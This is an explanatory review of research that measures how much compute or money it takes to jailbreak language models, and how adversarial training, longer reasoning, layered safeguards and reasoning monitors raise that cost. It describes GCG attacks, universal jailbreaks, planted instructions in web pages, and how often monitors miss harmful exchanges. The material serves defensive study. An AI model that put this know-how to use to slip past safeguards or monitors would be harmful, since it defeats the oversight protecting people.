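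Better attacks would shift the balance toward the attacker. The measured attack compute is what GCG needed, and a more efficient search would need less against the same model. The comparisons of attack and defense compute also cover only classifiers, so they don't show whether chat models would have similar slopes if developers trained them against attacks in the same way.

Finally, the slope doesn't measure the absolute price of an attack. In the October version, Howe et al. pointed out that making an attack 100 times more expensive matters very differently depending on whether it originally cost $0.01 or $10,000. The first attack would then cost $1, which would deter almost no serious attacker, and the second would cost $1 million. They proposed ending the comparison at the price where an attacker would do just as well to train a model without safeguards.

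## Cost as a measure of robustness in later research and deployed systems

### Testing a defense across budgets

Howe and colleagues end the ICML paper by advising researchers to measure how robustness changes as both attackers and defenders use more compute. They warn that a model that resists today's best attacks may still fail once models are larger and "attacks can be run for more iterations".

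Testing two defenses at only one level of attack compute can lead evaluators to choose the wrong one. Suppose a 100-step attack succeeds 2% of the time against defense A and 4% of the time against defense B. Suppose also that each doubling of attack compute doubles the odds of success against A but multiplies them by only 1.41 against B. The attack is then equally likely to succeed against either defense at about 420 steps, and at 10,000 steps it succeeds 67% of the time against A and 29% against B.

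An experiment that follows the advice could look like this:

1. Choose four model sizes from one family and train each with 1, 4 and 16 units of defense compute, which gives 12 models per defense.
2. Attack every model with 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps, and repeat this with an attack that was absent from training.
3. Estimate the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, and fit a slope for each model size.
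4. Before testing the largest model, predict its result from the smaller ones.

Testing against an unfamiliar attack matters because Howe and colleagues found even worse slopes for the defender when the attack or threat model differed from the one used in training. The prediction tests whether the trend is reliable enough to use for planning.

Such trends can also help separate problems that scale will solve from those that need new methods. If the compute needed for attacks grows faster than the compute needed for defense as models get larger, developers may only need to keep scaling. If the slope stays below 1 and larger models gain nothing, they need new methods. Some cases will stay unclear. For example, none of the models in the 2025 paper resisted attack strings placed at the start of the text, but Howe and colleagues suspect that this kind of generalization also improves with scale,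 which only tests on larger models could settle.

### More computation for each answer

The FAR.AI team used the defender's compute for training, whereas *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examines compute used while the model answers. The researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. They varied how long the models reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, and did not train the models against the attacks.

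Longer reasoning usually pushed the success rate of a fixed attack toward zero on tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic problems with misleading text inserted. The same happened in most tests where a model read a web page with planted instructions. Longer reasoning helped little when an automated attacker could freely rephrase harmful requests, and the attacker needed only a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues say this is because it was often unclear whether answering the rephrased request broke the rules.

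They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at all three levels in between, and each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the doubling from lowest to highest is approximate.

These results extend the FAR.AI work to another kind of defense, but they don't provide a comparable slope because Zaremba and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in different units for different attacks, such as attempts or optimization steps. Developers run adversarial training once, while longer reasoning uses extra compute on every answer. A model with 1 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOPs to write 1,000 extra tokens. The 1.8 × 10^18 FLOPs of adversarial training in the earlier example equal the extra compute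 for 900,000 such answers, or about two hours of requests for a service that receives 10 million a day. However, longer reasoning also improves ordinary answers, so not all of this extra compute is for security.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, challenged the result but confirmed part of it. They tested 12 open models with between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Like Zaremba and colleagues, they found no clear gain on harmful requests.

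Their objection concerns reasoning that the attacker can read, as is the case with open models and some commercial ones. Every extra token is then another chance to reveal something harmful, such as a password. If each token carries a probability *p* of doing so, the probability of at least one leak in *L* tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With *p* = 0.0001, the chance of at least one malicious token is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Real probabilities vary from token to token, but Wu and colleagues also found that failures became more likely as reasoning got longer. When they counted malicious text in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning lengthened. The harm from such text depends on the attacker's goal. A leaked password does harm even if it appears only in the reasoning, while a planted instruction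 may do none unless the model acts on it.

Longer reasoning also seems to help less if a model has little robustness to begin with. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, compared three models that interpret images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. To increase the compute per answer, they simply repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt. They then counted how many steps a gradient-based attack on the image needed to succeed, averaged over three questions about each of four images:

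| Model | Adversarial training | Steps without the instruction | Steps with five repetitions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 19% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 37% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 149% |

Their explanation is that a model can follow a defensive instruction only if it can still interpret the attacked image, which adversarial training teaches it to do. When they limited the attack to a smaller change in the image, the lightly trained model also benefited more clearly.

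In another test, McDonald and colleagues asked models to identify objects in images that other researchers had already altered. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of the model with extensive adversarial training from 62% to 73%. A 90-billion-parameter model without such training, tested on a harder version, improved only from 27% to 27.5%. These results support FAR.AI's finding that size alone is an unreliable defense. They also give developers another reason to use adversarial training, which made the compute later used for reasoning more effective. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Without step-by-step reasoning, the extensively trained model scored 62% on these images, compared with 69.5% for the model without adversarial training. The experiments used images and mostly small models, so the pattern may differ for text.

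### Risk plotted against attack compute

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) compares different kinds of attack by the total FLOPs they use, including those of any helper model that writes or judges attempts. It plots the average total per request against the share of harmful requests the target has answered, and summarizes this risk–compute curve by the compute at which the share reaches 50%.

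The measure counts a ready-made jailbreak copied from the internet as zero. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which compared attacks by total FLOPs, had pointed out this limitation and argued that developers would soon block such attacks.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per attack. The compute GCG needed to reach 50% rose 20-fold between the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, from 20 trillion to 400 trillion FLOPs. For a low-compute attack built from ready-made templates, it rose only 2.8-fold, from 8.2 trillion to 22.8 trillion. They conclude that model size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

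Most of the 20-fold increase in attack compute comes from the larger model's size. It has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much compute, and the number of steps must have risen only about 1.3-fold. This agrees with the 2025 FAR.AI paper, in which Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number of steps to break. The attacker still needs 20 times as much compute, but little of the increase reflects greater resistance.

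The absolute figures need some caution because they probably include less of the judge's compute than the paper's formula implies. Under that formula, one call to the 8-billion-parameter judge takes about 32 trillion FLOPs, which is more than the total compute reported for the template attack on either model.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that later training can reduce robustness. They followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through three stages of training after pretraining. The template attack needed 52 trillion FLOPs to reach 50% after the first stage, 41 trillion after the second and 26 trillion after the third. A developer who measures robustness only after the first stage could therefore expect an attack on the final model to need twice as much compute as it does.

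Safety training also sometimes made models easier to attack. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was slightly more expensive to break with templates, but GCG's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the safety training used attacks in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. FAR.AI's tests had also shown that protection may not carry over to attacks unlike those in training.

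*Risk Under Pressure* extends the FAR.AI approach from classifiers to chat models and to several kinds of attack. But it does not measure the defender's compute, so it cannot test the finding that slopes are below 1. Its ten-step attacks are also short compared with the 128 steps that the FAR.AI team used.

### The price of breaking deployed models

Companies keep the internals of their best models private, so outsiders usually can't run GCG on them or count FLOPs. Attackers pay for model access and experts' time. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison in dollars, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

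The team looked for universal jailbreaks, each of which makes a model answer most harmful questions in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They combined mostly public techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tested the successful ones on 24 new requests and those that succeeded again on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

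| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures are for random search, although most of the jailbreaks came from the expert's attacks. About one random attack in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, compared with three in four of the expert's. The $14,000 figure in FAR.AI's announcement *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound. After 1,000 failures, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker would expect to need more than 300 tries.

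These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a real criminal's budget. The count of jailbreaks is probably too low, because the automated graders missed 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. On the other hand, Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

More importantly, they left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be the most effective against strong safeguards. FAR.AI's own warning from 2025 therefore applies here. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero in the table, to help with cyberattacks.

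The gap between the models seems to reflect their developers' effort more than the models' ability. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models, which fits FAR.AI's results on model size. Progress can also be confined to one domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four domains.

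In November 2026, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, still covered only the four July models. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt obtains help with chemical weapons, which was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 12 tries on Gemini 4 Neon and 50 on GPT-6.2 Astra for an even chance of success. These numbers can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices because a single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

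The price of an attack is also hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker gains. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability an attacker gains, their breadth and their ease of use.

### Gleave's change of view

Gleave has become more optimistic since calling the balance "very offense dominated" in 2024. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, Gleave recalled working in the field for a decade and long doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness. But when attackers seek detailed harmful assistance over many messages, Gleave now thinks "it's defense dominant with the right technologies".

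One reason is that such assistance is much harder to obtain than a wrong label. An attacker can fool a classifier with one small change, but a chatbot has to interpret a harmful project correctly and assist with it for thousands of tokens without triggering any safeguard. Suppose a project takes 20 exchanges and a monitor misses each harmful exchange 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, the attacker has about a 12% chance of completing all 20 undetected. Additional safeguards lower this chance further, but by less if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

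Developers can also respond after an attack. Gleave estimated that experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-protected models. Once the developer discovers the jailbreak, it can retrain a separate filter with little compute. If finding a jailbreak takes three weeks and the developer blocks it after one week of use, an attacker who works on one at a time has access for one week in four. The attacker has to search again after each block, whereas in FAR.AI's experiments the model stayed fixed while the attacker searched.

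The FAR.AI papers compared growth rates, whereas Gleave's new judgment is about whether defenders can stop most attackers in practice. Gleave gives no measured slope for layered safeguards. Both claims could be true, because defense could cost far more than a single attack and still be worth buying.

Gleave also made large exceptions:

- Well-resourced attackers, such as governments and major criminal groups, can afford weeks of expert work.
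- Many requests have both harmful and legitimate uses, especially in cybersecurity, and refusing them all would hurt defenders.
- Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't enforce outside filters. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), it reported success rates of 98–100% for low-skill attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

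The optimistic case also relies heavily on reading models' reasoning. Asked to choose a single safeguard, Gleave picked a monitor that reads the full transcript, with the model forced to reason first, because jailbroken models usually still write about the harmful plan in their reasoning. That safeguard works only while models reason in text that people can read, and developers may not keep reasoning readable. According to The Cognitive Revolution, even a proposal that developers notify each other before training models with unreadable reasoning met resistance at a FAR.AI workshop, over fears of leaking intellectual property.

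A small change in a monitor's reliability can greatly change an attacker's chance of getting through. In the 20-exchange example, if the monitor missed 98% of harmful exchanges instead of 90%, that chance would rise from 12% to 67%.

Gleave's case would be weaker, but not refuted, if models' reasoning became unreadable, because monitors can also read the user's messages and the model's answers, and the attacker needs the harmful information to appear in those answers. The loss would matter most when each message looks innocent and only the reasoning reveals the attacker's purpose. To measure how much the reasoning monitor contributes, testers could repeat the same expert search on successive models, with and without the monitor, and record how many weeks each search takes.
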